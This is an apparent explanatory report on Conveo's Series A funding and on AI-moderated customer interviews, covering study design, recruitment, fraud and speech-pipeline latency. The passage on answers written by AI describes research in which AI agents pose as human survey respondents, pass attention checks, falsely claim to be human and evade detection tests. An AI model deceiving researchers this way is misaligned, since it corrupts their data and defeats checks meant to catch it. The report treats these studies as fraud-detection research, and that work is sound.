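# Conveo's $50 million Series A and the use of AI to interview customers

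## The funding round, the company and the basics of customer research

Conveo is a young software company with Belgian founders. It sells large consumer brands a way to interview their customers without a human interviewer. An AI moderator is software that asks a participant questions by voice or video, listens to the answers and chooses follow-up questions. Other software then analyses the recordings. Companies have interviewed customers for decades, but usually only a few dozen at a time, because a trained person had to conduct every interview. Conveo wants to remove that limit, and a group of venture investors invested $50 million in the company in September 2026.

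### The announcement

Conveo (2026) announced on 2 September 2026 that DST Global Partners, Balderton Capital, Visionaries, 6 Degrees Capital and Y Combinator had invested $50 million in its Series A, bringing its total funding to $55.8 million. A Series A is usually a start-up's first large sale of shares to venture investors. It follows a smaller seed round, which pays for a first product and the search for customers. The investors receive part of the company and are not owed repayment. They profit if they can later sell their shares for more, typically when a bigger company buys the start-up or the start-up lists on a stock exchange.

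Venture investors expect many of their investments to fail. In a slide deck marked 2021, Balderton Capital sketched a model fund of 20 to 25 early-stage investments in which about half are written off and a few very large successes supply most of the return. A funding round therefore shows that professional investors think the company has some chance of becoming very large, but it gives research buyers only weak evidence about the quality of the interviews.

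According to the deck, Balderton was then aiming to invest an average of $12 million in a first Series A for 15–20% of the company, which implies a valuation of $60 million to $80 million after the investment. If Conveo's investors together took a similar share for their $50 million, the company would be worth $250 million to $333 million. This range is only a hypothetical calculation, since Conveo disclosed neither a valuation nor the share it sold when it announced the round.

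Conveo says it will use the money to expand in the United States while it turns its product from a research tool into what it calls infrastructure for the whole enterprise. The clearest example of this change is StoryLines, its newest product, which repeats interviews on a topic and keeps the results searchable together, so that a brand does not start from nothing with each study. According to Tech.eu's *Conveo raises $50M to scale its AI-powered consumer intelligence platform*, the money will also fund further development of the platform. In *Conveo Raises $50M Series A* (2026), Boris Bogaert of Pitchdrive, an early investor, describes software agents that would act on the findings in marketing and innovation as well as in research. Nobody has said how much money each of these will receive, so an outsider cannot tell how much will go into sales staff and how much into better interviews.

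The list of five investors is also incomplete, as at least eight took part. Bogaert writes that Pitchdrive first backed Conveo in July 2024 and invested again in this round. According to manda.be's *Conveo dedicates $50 million Series A round*, Entourage Capital and Syndicate One, two other investors from the seed round, also invested again.

### Who led the round

In most rounds one firm, the lead investor, negotiates the price and terms with the company, examines its accounts and customers most closely, and usually invests the most. The other investors then join on the same terms, so the price reflects the lead's judgement.

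Accounts differ on who led Conveo's round. Metinko (2026), in *Conveo raises $50M for consumer insights* for the news site Axios, reported that DST Global led, citing Conveo's chief executive, Dieter De Mesmaeker. Conveo named no leader in its own release, and the company database Dealroom names Balderton. Someone might easily have assumed that Balderton led, because James Wise of Balderton is the only partner of an investing firm quoted in Conveo's release, and Balderton describes itself in an old slide deck as always looking to lead.

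Metinko's report is the strongest evidence that DST Global led the round, because it relies on an on-the-record statement by Conveo's chief executive, who took part in the deal. A database entry is at best a second-hand record of such a statement. Conveo also listed DST first among its investors, which is consistent with the claim but doesn't prove it. Some doubt remains because this is one man's account and his company left the point out of its own announcement, so the claim is best attributed to him. He already expects to raise more money in the first half of 2027.

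### The founders and the earlier money

Hendrik Van Hove, the other co-founder, had the idea while running surveys and interviews at the management consultancy McKinsey. He told McGregor (2026), in *Steve Jobs didn’t trust focus groups to inform product design*, that he realised AI could change how people conduct interviews during a project for a large pharmaceutical company. According to Supernova Fest's *Hendrik Van Hove*, a speaker biography, he had run hundreds of interviews at McKinsey for due diligence, the checks a buyer makes on a company before acquiring it. In BeBeez's *Conveo secures €4.9 million to transform market research industry* (2025), he complained about the scheduling, note-taking and nights of analysis that interviews required, not about interviewing itself.

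Before Conveo, De Mesmaeker co-founded DataCamp, an online school for data skills, and was its chief technology officer. BeBeez reports that while there he saw businesses make expensive decisions based on too little research. Torre's *Dieter Mesmaeker*, an unverified career profile, lists him as Conveo's technology chief from February 2024 and its chief executive from January 2025. De Mesmaeker mentions in *Discussing our Engineering Culture* that Maarten, the current technology chief, also used to work at DataCamp.

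In the summer of 2024, the company went through Y Combinator, an American accelerator that buys small stakes in very young companies and coaches them in batches for a few months. In the launch post, Y Combinator's *Conveo*, three founders introduced themselves as "Ben, Hendrik, and Dieter" and offered other start-ups in the programme 50 free interviews in return for feedback. The post doesn't give Ben's surname. By March 2025 press reports named only Van Hove and De Mesmaeker. Conveo's 2026 release and its current entry in Y Combinator's *Jobs at Conveo* also name only those two, without explanation. An investor would want to know whether the third founder left and kept any shares, but this matters less to someone commissioning a study.

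Conveo says in a job advertisement, Work at Startup's *Senior Engineering Legend*, that its first strong interest came from makers of consumer goods. A seed round followed in March 2025. FinSMEs' *Conveo Raises $5.3M in Funding* (2025) lists the backers as Y Combinator, 6 Degrees Capital, Entourage Capital, Pitchdrive and Syndicate One.

Conveo's funding adds up to the reported total of $55.8 million: $500,000 in June 2024, a $5.3 million seed round and the $50 million Series A. Extruct AI's *Conveo Analysis* records the first $500,000, which matches the standard sum that Y Combinator gives each start-up, according to University of Waterloo's *Jeff An discusses his startup Momentic, Y Combinator & UWaterloo*. Only the $50 million is new. manda.be reports that the whole $55.8 million will go towards American expansion, which cannot be right, since the company had already been spending the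 earlier money.

Accounts differ on two smaller points, when Conveo was founded and where it is based. Conveo's release says it was founded after graduating from Y Combinator, but it joined the programme as a company, and manda.be gives April 2024 as the founding date. Conveo also says its headquarters are in New York and its engineers in Belgium, while Research Live's *Conveo secures $50m funding* places the headquarters in Belgium and Y Combinator lists London. Such discrepancies are common enough in a firm that has grown to about 80 people and is moving its base across the Atlantic, but a buyer should still check which legal entity signs the contract and holds the recordings.

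### Surveys and interviews

A survey is a form of quantitative research that asks many people the same fixed questions, mostly with a list of answers to choose from, so that the researcher can count the replies. A qualitative interview asks fewer people open questions and lets them answer at length, because the researcher wants to know why people think or behave as they do. In a focus group, a related method, several participants talk together. Surveys cost little per person and produce percentages, but the survey writer has to know the plausible answers beforehand. If the writer misses a reason, it will not be on the list, and few respondents will add it under "other".

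Researchers have put up with small numbers of interviews because 20 conversations will probably uncover a problem that one customer in ten has. If every customer with the problem would mention it in a good interview, the chance that at least one of 20 randomly chosen customers brings it up is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Twenty interviews are too few to estimate accurately what share of customers have the problem, since the margin of error on a percentage from 20 people can be as wide as 22 points in either direction, against about 3 points for 1,000 people.

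If a problem is rarer, affecting only one customer in a hundred, 20 interviews will uncover it less than a fifth of the time, while 1,000 interviews will almost certainly uncover it. This is the best argument for what the trade calls "qual at scale", and it is close to the one Van Hove makes. He told McGregor that with a thousand interviews a month, a company can start to ask what it does not know that it does not know. Both calculations assume that the researcher chooses participants at random, but people who sign up for paid research are not a random sample of a brand's customers. Most online surveys have the same weakness, and adding more participants does not fix it.

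### The moderator, the guide and the probe

A moderator conducts the interview, which involves putting people at ease, asking questions, keeping track of time and deciding when to explore an answer further. The moderator follows an interview guide, also called a discussion guide or topic guide, which is a written plan of topics, objectives and questions. Using the same guide makes interviews comparable with one another. The guide cannot include every probe, or follow-up question, because probes respond to what the participant has just said. An interview with fixed open questions and no follow-ups is called a static interview and is in effect a survey with open-ended questions.

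Suppose a maker of laundry detergent wants to know why people try its refill pouches once and then go back to bottles. A woman tells the moderator she stopped buying the pouches because they were too expensive. A static interview would move on to the next question, and the analyst would record price as her reason. The moderator instead probes by asking what she was comparing the price with. She says the bottle, but then corrects herself and explains that the pouch costs less per wash, but she spills so much when she pours that it never lasts. Her first answer would lead the company to cut its price, while her second would lead it to redesign the spout.

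The wording of the probe matters as much as the decision to ask it. If the moderator had asked whether the pouch was hard to pour, the woman might have agreed out of politeness, and the company would have learned only what it already suspected. Her answer also doesn't show how many other customers spill detergent. The company needs a count for that, and Conveo lets clients combine closed survey questions and open questions with probes in the same study, as Bogaert describes.

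In March 2025, Conveo said that more than half of valuable insights came from its software's follow-up questions, BeBeez reported. Its later recruiting text on Y Combinator's jobs page puts the share at over 70%. Neither figure comes with a definition of an insight or a counting method, so the increase could reflect better software, different studies or a looser count. Researchers largely agree that follow-up questions are worth asking, but the company's percentages are little help in judging how well a machine chooses them.

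Some researchers doubt that choosing good questions is enough. Simon Shaw, who directs behavioural science at the research consultancy Trinity McQueen and sits on the board of the Association of Qualitative Research, told McGregor that he sees AI moderation as a supplement to interviews between people. He thinks the software extracts information, whereas a good human interviewer builds a relationship in which trust and unexpected turns lead participants to say things they had not planned to. Van Hove partly agrees, and told McGregor that Conveo was not trying to be better than a human and that a researcher in someone's home notices things AI cannot.

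Human and AI interviewers also share a limit, because customers may describe a problem without suggesting a solution. The woman in the example describes a nuisance but never asks for a better spout, so the company has to find the remedy. Steve Jobs went further in a 1998 interview that McGregor recalls. He was wary of using focus groups to design complex products because people often do not know what they want until someone shows it to them. Conveo's founders answer that patterns across hundreds or thousands of conversations can reveal needs that no single customer puts into words. That is plausible for a recurring frustration like the spilled detergent, but harder to believe when customers have nothing to compare a product with.

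### The four stages of a study

A study goes through the same four stages whether a person or an AI asks the questions. In the first, planning and recruitment, the researcher establishes what the client has to decide, writes the interview guide and finds the right participants. The second stage is the interviews. In the third, analysis, the researcher goes through the transcripts, labels passages by theme and compares what different people said. The last stage is the report, which presents the findings to those who will act on them, usually with quotations or video clips.

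Conveo's founders described much the same sequence in their 2024 launch post. The client uploads a guide or has the software draft one, then sends a link to its own customers or draws on a panel, a pool of people who have agreed to take part in research for payment. The AI moderator holds the interviews, and the software picks out themes and quotes for the client to share with colleagues. De Mesmaeker told the press in 2025 that 90% of the time in qualitative research is spent on work that software could take over, though he did not break the figure down by stage. Mistakes are harder to correct at some stages than at others. An analyst who misreads a transcript can reread it, but if the study recruited the wrong people, or the moderator did not follow up on the remark about price, the only remedy is more interviews.

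## Planning a study and recruiting real participants

### Survey, AI moderator or human interviewer

Planning starts from the decision the client has to make. If the detergent maker already knows that some customers spill from its refill pouch and wants to know how many, it needs a survey. If it has no idea why people go back to bottles, it needs interviews, and an AI moderator suits these well because the topic is narrow and there are plenty of customers to ask. If a supermarket chain has stopped stocking the pouches, the detergent maker should send a person to ask why, because only one or two people at the chain know and they may be reluctant to explain.

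Conveo's staff divide interviews between human moderators and software in about the same way. Achrekar (2026), in *AI Moderator*, recommends human moderators for high-stakes strategy, sensitive topics and exploratory work without a structured guide. She recommends software for research in several countries and for testing concepts in 50 to 100 interviews or more. Her colleague de Hemptinne (2025), in *AI Moderators for B2B Interviews*, would also use human moderators for interviews with executives, workshops and specialist fields where word choice can have regulatory consequences.

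Outside researchers are more cautious than Conveo about interview length. The research company Forrester, in *AI-Moderated Interviews Expand How Teams Conduct Customer Research*, advises keeping AI-moderated interviews under 30 minutes and using them for quick, directional findings. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering*, Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) had a customised version of ChatGPT interview software professionals and students in Brazil for 10 to 15 minutes each. They recommend it only for short, focused, low-risk interviews. De Hemptinne says Conveo's interviews with business customers average 30 minutes and have run to three hours.

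The advice on sensitive topics conflicts. Achrekar assigns them to human moderators, yet in the same article she says people are more open with software when they might otherwise try to look good. Forrester also thinks software can encourage openness, because people don't expect it to judge them. *Can AI moderate?* (Quirk's, 2025) describes Zeldis Research's pilot of ten AI-moderated interviews about online therapy. Participants said afterward that they wanted a person for anything emotional, although they said this to a human moderator. Both views may be right, since someone hiding how rarely he washes his sheets holds back for a different reason than someone describing depression.

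Cost matters less when a study needs only a few interviews. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculated that about $5,000 would buy either 150 half-hour interviews moderated by AI or 30 moderated by a professional. At the paper's professional rate of $150 per interview, talking to eight supermarket buyers would cost $1,200, which is a small sum for a company that wants to understand why it lost a large retailer.

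### Writing the guide

The researcher has to spell out in the guide what a full answer would contain, because an AI moderator has only the guide and its general training to work from. An experienced interviewer can work from a few headings and fill the gaps with judgement.

Deng and colleagues, who studied buyers of windows and doors, wrote each open-ended part of their interview guide in two forms. In the static interview, participants saw a fixed question about how they had replaced their windows or doors, with a list of points to cover, and recorded one spoken answer. The AI moderator instead received the objective of understanding the whole purchase and chose its own questions. The objective covered what triggered the purchase, who was involved, which options people considered and how they felt about the result. The human moderators had both versions.

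A guide for the refill pouches could use the same contrast:

| Part of the guide | Static interview | AI-moderated interview |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "Why did you go back to buying bottles?" | "Tell me about the last refill pouch you bought." |
| What to find out | Whatever the participant offers | What prompted the purchase; how the participant used the pouch, from opening it to throwing it away; what they compared the price with; what they bought next |
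| Probes | None | One or two |
| Guidance | None | If an answer is general, ask about a particular occasion. Do not suggest that anything is wrong with the pouch. |

When a participant says the pouch was too expensive, the AI moderator can check her answer against the objective and find that she hasn't covered the price comparison or how she used the pouch. It has a probe for each. The objective covers use "from opening it to throwing it away" because someone who describes all of that will probably mention a spill. If the researcher had written "find out whether the pouch spills", the moderator might have asked about spills directly and suggested the answer.

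Another vendor's manual, *Best Practices for Asking Questions with the Interview Agent (AI-Led Interviews)*, gives similar advice. It replaces "Do you think the checkout was easy and intuitive?" with a question about what using the checkout was like, and recommends only one or two priorities for probing.

Conveo's manual uses "objective" in a slightly different sense, to mean a question for the analysis to answer. Instructions for probing belong with each interview question, so a researcher should put the price comparison in the guidance for the relevant question as well. Conveo warns that this guidance can influence what the AI moderator says aloud, so it should not mention an unreleased spout.

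### Probing limits, branches and tests

Without a limit on follow-up questions, an AI moderator could spend the whole interview on the first interesting answer. For each ordinary question, Conveo lets the researcher choose no follow-ups, up to one, one or two, or two to five. Its automatic setting allows none to five. Ten questions at the deepest setting would produce 30 to 60 answers. De Hemptinne estimates one to three minutes per question depending on depth, so those ten questions could fill Forrester's half hour. It is better to save the deepest setting for the few questions that bear directly on the decision.

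Customers with different histories also need different questions, so the guide needs branches. Deng and colleagues had separate branches for past customers of the brand, people who knew it but had never bought from it, and people who had never heard of it. The detergent maker would want separate branches for people who still buy pouches, people who stopped, and people who never tried one. Otherwise the AI moderator may ask someone who has never bought a pouch why she stopped buying them.

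Each branch of the interview guide needs its own test. Three branches in two languages make six routes, so testing each one twice takes 12 interviews. Conveo recommends such tests and says its automatic review of a guide cannot prove that the design is valid or that every route works. The records also need checking, because in two of the 66 submissions that Gheyi and colleagues analysed, the interview covered one topic while the accompanying questionnaire named the other.

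Researchers can also rehearse with simulated participants. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) describes a test environment for AI interviewers and reports evidence that its test results predict how the interviewers perform with real people. Its developers ran five AI interviewers on three topics, first with simulated participants and then with 450 real ones. A rehearsal could show that an interviewer repeats itself, but it is less likely to show that a question confuses customers, because simulated participants have never used the product.

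Practitioners have run into more basic faults. Zeldis Research found that the platform it used, which it did not name, had no branching, counted some respondents twice and allowed no changes once the study was live. Conveo offers branching and lets researchers unlock a guide, but it still restricts edits during fieldwork. Even when a change is permitted, people interviewed before and after it have answered different questions, so it is better to find the mistake in the 12 test interviews.

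### How many interviews are enough

Researchers usually plan the number of interviews around saturation, the point at which further interviews add few new themes or needs. In *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews*, Squire, Giombi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed five American health studies of 30 to 70 online interviews each and counted the codes, the labels that analysts attach to passages. In every study, 90% of the codes had appeared after 15 to 23 interviews, but new ones kept appearing almost until the end. The studies with more structured interview guides reached 90% sooner.

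Researchers can use these figures to set a budget, but not to decide when to stop interviewing. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020) proposes dividing the number of new themes in the latest two or three interviews by the number found in the first four to six. Suppose the first six interviews about pouches produce 20 themes and the next three add one. The ratio is 5%, which meets the looser of the paper's two thresholds, so the researcher could stop after nine interviews. The stricter threshold is 0%. Meeting either threshold doesn't guarantee that further interviews would produce no new themes.

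A human team can apply this rule during the study because it conducts only a few interviews at a time. An AI moderator may finish 300 overnight, and the researcher may learn only afterward that most of them repeated the first 25. Running the study in batches of about 20 interviews avoids this waste.

It can still be worth doing more interviews after reaching saturation. A problem that comes up only once is easy to dismiss as an oddity. Guest and colleagues cite a calculation by Fugard and Potts that 29 interviews give an 80% chance of hearing at least twice about a problem that one customer in ten has. Studies in several countries also need more interviews. In another study they cite, fewer than 16 interviews were enough at each of four sites, but it took 20 to 40 to identify the themes that the sites shared.

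More interviews do not make a panel representative. Suppose 10% of all pouch buyers have trouble with spills, but 20% of those on a panel do, perhaps because people who do paid research buy cheaper, flimsier packs. Twenty interviews would give an estimate of around 20%, with a margin of error of about 18 points either way. A thousand would shrink the margin to 2.5 points, making the company far more confident in an estimate that is still about twice the true rate.

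Using an AI moderator can also bias who takes part in a study. Forrester sensibly advises screening people for their willingness to talk to an AI, since the unwilling would probably drop out anyway, but this removes customers who dislike dealing with machines. Losing them hardly matters in a study of detergent, but it could ruin a study of why people avoid a bank's chatbot. Researchers can set quotas, which are targets for how many people of each age or country take part, but these balance only the characteristics that researchers choose to measure.

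### From invitation to usable interview

Researchers first have to choose where to find participants. A company's own customer list is best when it records who bought what, but a determined detergent maker sells through supermarkets, knows few of its buyers by name and will probably need a panel. Kavanagh of Conveo says the platform works with eight panel partners, two of which, Respondent and User Interviews, run entirely inside it. Conveo's *AI-led video interviews* also lists uploaded contacts, public links, QR codes and WhatsApp invitations as ways to reach participants.

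The screener comes next. Its main difficulty, as Conveo acknowledges in its advice, is that people who want the money look for the answer that will let them in. "Have you bought a detergent refill pouch?" makes that answer obvious. It is better to ask which of eight household products the person has bought in the past three months, and to include one that does not exist. Conveo's recruitment assistant writes neutral questions with plausible decoys like this, and the researcher decides which answers qualify or disqualify a person. The screener should cover behaviour as well as age and income. Conveo gives the example of a team that recruited "active mobile banking users" and got people who only ever checked their balance.

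Conveo says recruiting through Respondent usually costs a $6 fee plus $1 per minute, which comes to $36 for half an hour. Deng and colleagues paid participants from another panel, Prolific, $10 for about half an hour, plus a panel fee of $3.33. Respondent may cost more partly because its audiences are harder to find, but a buyer who wants ordinary shoppers should ask more than one panel for a quote.

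Finally, the researcher removes bad records. Deng and colleagues set their exclusion rules in advance and removed nine of 302 records from the AI-moderated and static groups. Eight were incomplete, and the ninth came from a participant who gave 58 words in reply to ten open questions. Researchers should write such rules before anyone sees the answers, or they will be tempted to discard opinions the client dislikes.

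All these losses add up. Suppose the detergent maker needs 100 usable interviews and assumes that 30% of the people it invites qualify, 80% of those finish and 90% of the finished interviews pass the checks. It must invite 100 ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9), or about 463 people:

| Stage | Assumed rate | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Invited and screened | | 463 |
| Qualify | 30% | 139 |
| Finish the interview | 80% | 111 |
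| Pass the checks | 90% | 100 |

The calculation assumes that everyone invited answers the screener. If only half do, the number of invitations doubles to 926. The qualifying rate matters most for unusual audiences. If only 5% of people qualify, the company has to screen nearly 2,800. It may also have to pay for the 11 interviews it discards, so the contract should specify who bears that cost.

### False identities and repeat participants

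Much of the bad data in online research comes from real people who lie about who they are. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Leib Litman of the panel company CloudResearch describes how his team tested respondents with a record of poor data on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Shown pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, 96% of these respondents gave the Indian name. The team also invited suspected bots to video interviews and found that they were people, many of whom spoke little English. Litman sells online samples and has a commercial interest in calming fears about bots, but the video interviews are strong evidence. However, the studies ran from 2018 to 2023, before AI agents were good at filling in surveys.

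Good interviewers do not always notice quickly that a participant is misrepresenting himself. *Chatbots in Disguise* (Singh, Garofalo and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to interview Americans who used chatbots for their mental health. The interviewers kept hearing fluent but vague answers. Some participants stayed off camera, and the time of day visible on screen did not match where they said they lived. After about 25 minutes of probing, one interviewer told a man he would be paid either way and asked him to be honest. He admitted that he hardly used chatbots for his mental health. He said that people like him give ChatGPT the study's description, have it play the interviewer, and rehearse the answers or read them out word for word.

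An AI moderator would struggle to repeat that success. Limited to two probes per question, it would have moved on long before the 25 minutes were up, and it would need instructions to offer an amnesty. The guide can at least include questions whose answers are hard to prepare, such as where the participant keeps the pouch and what happened the last time it ran out.

Some impostors work in groups. In User Interviews' *The Next Decade of Fraud in User Research*, a research instructor recalls a fraud ring that targeted three student projects in 2021 and repeatedly tried different screener answers to get in. Greenbook, a trade publication, reports that one fraudster in Venezuela claimed to earn up to $2,500 a month, roughly ten times the average urban salary there.

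Repeat participants do the most damage in small studies. If one person gives three of a study's 20 interviews, they supply 15% of the data, and their personal complaint can start to look like a common one. Abdi (2026), in *Survey Fraud Detection*, a guide for Conveo, points out that each panel checks only its own members, so a person who belongs to two panels can enter twice. The risk is greater on a platform that makes it easy to combine panels. Abdi says Conveo keeps one set of participant records across all panels, which is the right remedy if the records can identify a person who uses two email addresses and two phones.

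Abdi's guide also gives conflicting rules for removing suspicious cases. The text recommends setting aside a case with a single warning sign until a researcher has reviewed it, while the accompanying table says to keep the case if the answers are coherent and otherwise remove it. A buyer should ask Conveo which rule it applies. Honest people also trigger these checks, for example by taking part through a company network that hides their location.

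### Answers written by AI

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, November 2025) showed how well software could pose as a survey respondent. Westwood gave an AI agent an invented age, income, education and home state, a memory of its earlier answers and a general prompt of about 500 words. The agent moved the mouse like a person and typed with plausible mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch bots and careless people. When asked to type 17 if it was human and the first digits of pi if it was a language model, it typed 17 every time.

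Westwood showed that such an agent could work but did not show that many were already in use. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that filling in a survey from a link is much easier than joining a panel and passing its checks month after month. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is fair. Conveo's public links therefore need more care than its panels, because anyone with a link can give it to an agent.

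In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people they met in person, then ran the five that best separated the two groups on seven platforms. Of the people they had met, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. The failure rate was 6% on Prolific, which is not significantly different from the in-person rate, and 41% on Mechanical Turk. Some of those who failed may have been people pasting in text, so these figures are not exact counts of agents.

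A study that Prolific paid for had more encouraging results. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 suppliers and 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Westwood objects that outsiders cannot check the result because Prolific has not released its detector. Still, both studies found that the choice of panel matters a great deal. Zhang and colleagues did not test Respondent or User Interviews, the two panels most closely tied to Conveo. Respondent advertises an audited fraud rate of 0.3%, and a buyer should ask who did the audit and what counted as fraud.

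Zhang and colleagues had an expert who knew all their tests build an agent to evade them, and they never caught it. The agent cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1, so using it would have lost money. But at Conveo's usual rate of $15 for a 15-minute interview, an agent with the same running cost would make a profit of almost $9 each time. An agent that also had to speak and appear on camera would cost more to build and run, though.

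Real people who get help from a chatbot are probably more common than AI agents posing as participants. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a pilot on Prolific copied or pasted on a page with an open question. That does not prove they all used AI, but it is far more than the 6% who failed the tests for agents. Zhang and colleagues concede that their tests may miss this kind of help.

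### Does video keep them out?

Achrekar claims that platforms like Conveo use voice and video capture for "filtering out bots and synthetic respondents" before they spoil the data. Abdi calls video the hardest check to fake and says a bot cannot simulate fleeting facial expressions. Neither cites a test of how well Conveo detects fake respondents. Abdi's guide still contains a note in which an editor asks for a source on how common fraud is, or for the claim to be cut.

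The claim is plausible for the agents that Westwood and Zhang's team studied, because those agents typed and clicked. A participant who has to speak on camera needs much more equipment to cheat. But the most effective test that Zhang's team found looks for unnatural typing, so it doesn't work on spoken answers. Conveo could still use such a test in the screener before the interview.

Video does little against dishonest humans. Litman's suspects and the man who had rehearsed with ChatGPT were real people, so they would have passed any test of whether a person was present. Conveo also lets participants pause an interview and continue later, which helps busy doctors but also gives participants a chance to consult a chatbot. Reviewers may notice a participant's eyes moving along lines of text, but only if they watch the recording.

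The claim is weakest on synthetic voices and faces. Abdi writes that hesitation shows real thought that a rehearsed answer cannot reproduce. *Can You Tell It's AI? (2026)*, a study of fake phone calls, gives reason to doubt this. Listeners often mentioned filler words, hesitations and pauses when explaining how they judged whether a voice was human, and one of the scripts had "uh" and "um" written into it. A fraudster could likewise add hesitations to make a synthetic voice seem human.

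Seeing a participant's face is no longer a reliable check against fraud either. Conveo's rival Listen Labs says in *AI Customer Research Fraud Detection Guide 2026* that tools which check only one signal, such as the face, have had limited success against advanced deepfakes. Listen Labs sells a system that combines several signals, so it has a reason to stress this. Great Question's *How to recognise, prevent & respond to fraud in qualitative UX research* distinguishes fully artificial participants from real people who use software to disguise themselves live. The second group may be harder to catch, since a person can answer unexpected questions while the software changes only the face.

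Little public evidence shows how often any of this happens in paid interviews. Conveo's claim is therefore reasonable for simple bots, wrong if a buyer takes it to cover false identities, and unproven for deepfakes. The trade magazine Quirk's, in *Why human expertise remains essential in qualitative research*, recommends requiring cameras and having a live moderator run at least some interviews. Calling back ten participants at random would be a cheap version of this.

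A large buyer could also test the platform directly, with Conveo's agreement. It would send in 20 real customers and 20 impostors, some reading from a chatbot and others using a synthetic voice or face. It would then count how many impostors get through and how many customers are wrongly rejected. A test this small could expose a poor system but would not be enough to certify a good one, because even if Conveo caught all 20 impostors, it might still miss up to 14% of similar ones.

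## How the software conducts an interview

Most AI moderators pass each spoken answer through a chain of separate models. One turns the speech into text, another writes the next question, and a third reads it aloud. Developers call this a cascaded design, as in Twilio's *A Guide to Core Latency in AI Voice Agents (Cascaded Edition)*.

Vendors rarely publish the details of their chains, but Deng and colleagues describe in detail the commercial platform they used for their interviews about windows and doors. They don't name the start-up that built it, so their description shows how such a product can work, but Conveo's may work differently.

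### One answer, step by step

Suppose that platform is interviewing the woman who gave up on detergent pouches. When it asks what she was comparing the price with, she says "the bottle", pauses, then corrects herself and brings up the spills.

Her browser records the sound and, after her turn, sends it to a server, where gpt-4o-transcribe, a speech recognition model from OpenAI, converts it into text. The platform also gives the model the moderator's last question and some terms from the study, to help it distinguish words that sound alike, such as "pouch" and "couch". But when the recording is unclear, the question and terms might also bias the transcript towards the words the researcher expected.

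The platform adds her words to the conversation so far and sends it all to GPT-5.1, a large language model, which also has the interview guide. GPT-5.1 writes the moderator's next turn, which can be a request for clarification, a follow-up on the same topic, or a move to the next section of the guide.

The start-up set the model's temperature to 0. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and the temperature controls how often it picks a less likely one. At 0 it always picks the most likely token, so two people who gave identical answers would get nearly identical follow-up questions. Real participants word their answers differently, so their interviews still diverge. The setting makes the moderator more consistent, but any flaw in its questioning will also recur across interviews.

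A separate limit stops each response at 300 tokens, or roughly 225 English words. That is far too long for a spoken question, so the limit only prevents extremely long responses, and the instructions have to keep the questions short.

Finally, OpenAI's tts-1 model turns the text into speech in a stock voice called alloy. Participants in the study took about 30 turns each in the open-ended sections and spoke for an average of 16 seconds at a time.

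Developers can replace any model in the chain. Allbert, Yazdani and colleagues (2025) compared five combinations of speech recognition, language model and speech synthesis, using data sampled from more than 300,000 job interviews conducted by AI. Conveo uses voices from ElevenLabs in at least some interviews. When Conveo has no voice for a language, participants read the questions on screen and answer aloud. Changing the language model halfway through a study is like changing the interviewer, so a buyer should ask which models a vendor uses and whether it will keep them fixed until the study ends.

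### Knowing when someone has finished

The software has to work out whether a silence is the end of an answer or only a pause, a task known as turn detection. It can interrupt the speaker or wait too long. "The bottle" could be a complete answer. If the software spoke then, the woman might never correct herself, and the company would go on believing that the price was the problem. If it waited three seconds after every answer, it would miss fewer corrections, but participants would start to wonder whether it was still working.

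The simplest way to detect the end of a speaker's turn is voice activity detection. A neural network classifies short stretches of sound as speech or silence, and the software ends the turn once the silence has lasted for a set time. LiveKit, which sells tools for building voice software, described this method in *Using a transformer to improve end of turn detection* and called it the most common technique at the time.

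Treating a pause as the end of an answer suits interviews badly, because people stop to think. AI Engineer, a conference organiser, describes a 2025 demonstration in which a speaker tried to tell an AI interviewer about a project. The interviewer kept asking new questions during his pauses, until he said that the worst part of the project was being interrupted by the interviewer. Pauses may also be more common with software than with people. Deng and colleagues found that near-silence made up 27% of the audio they analysed from AI-moderated interviews and 21% from human-moderated ones. They suggest hesitation, extra thinking or adjustment to the software as possible reasons.

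Some detectors also analyse the words. A text-based detector can identify "I was comparing it with" as unfinished, but it cannot determine whether "the bottle" is. LiveKit's *Solving end-of-turn detection* gives the example of a customer who orders a pizza, pauses, and may or may not add garlic bread. The words before the pause are the same either way, but a speaker's pitch often drops at the end of a thought, so LiveKit's newer detector analyses the sound directly.

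In LiveKit's own benchmark, the new detector had a false-cutoff rate of 9.9% with a delay of 300 milliseconds and 4.5% with a delay of 600. If those rates applied to each turn in a 30-turn interview, the moderator would interrupt about three times at the faster setting and once or twice at the slower one. LiveKit considers the problem solved for software built on its tools. That may be true for simple tasks such as taking pizza orders, but a researcher should still choose the slower setting, because losing a respondent's correction does more damage than waiting another 300 milliseconds.

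Conveo largely avoids the problem by letting participants decide when a recorded spoken answer is finished. They use a microphone control to start speaking and to send their answer. The woman can pause after "the bottle" for as long as she likes, but she might press send too soon and leave out her afterthought.

The button also makes the exchange less like a conversation. Human interviewers often say "yes" or "mmm" during an answer to keep the participant talking. Ivey, Field and Xiao (2026) had to allow for these interjections when they divided interview transcripts into responses for *What Makes a Good Response?*. The AI moderator can't encourage participants this way because it replies only after they have recorded and sent an answer.

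### How long the participant waits

Picovoice's *Voice UX* cites research by Stivers and colleagues that found a median gap of about 200 milliseconds between speakers across ten languages. People can reply this quickly because they start planning a reply before the other person has finished. A chain of models does most of its work after the speaker stops, and each model adds to the delay.

Published figures allow a rough estimate of the total delay. LiveKit reports an average delay of 543 milliseconds when its detector has a false-cutoff rate of 5%. For the later steps, AI Engineer cites a tutorial whose system took 755 milliseconds to get the first output from the language model, detect a complete sentence and synthesise the speech. The system used streaming, so it began speaking before the language model had finished writing. The 755 milliseconds exclude speech recognition and playback,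 so the table adds an assumed 200 milliseconds for these and the network.

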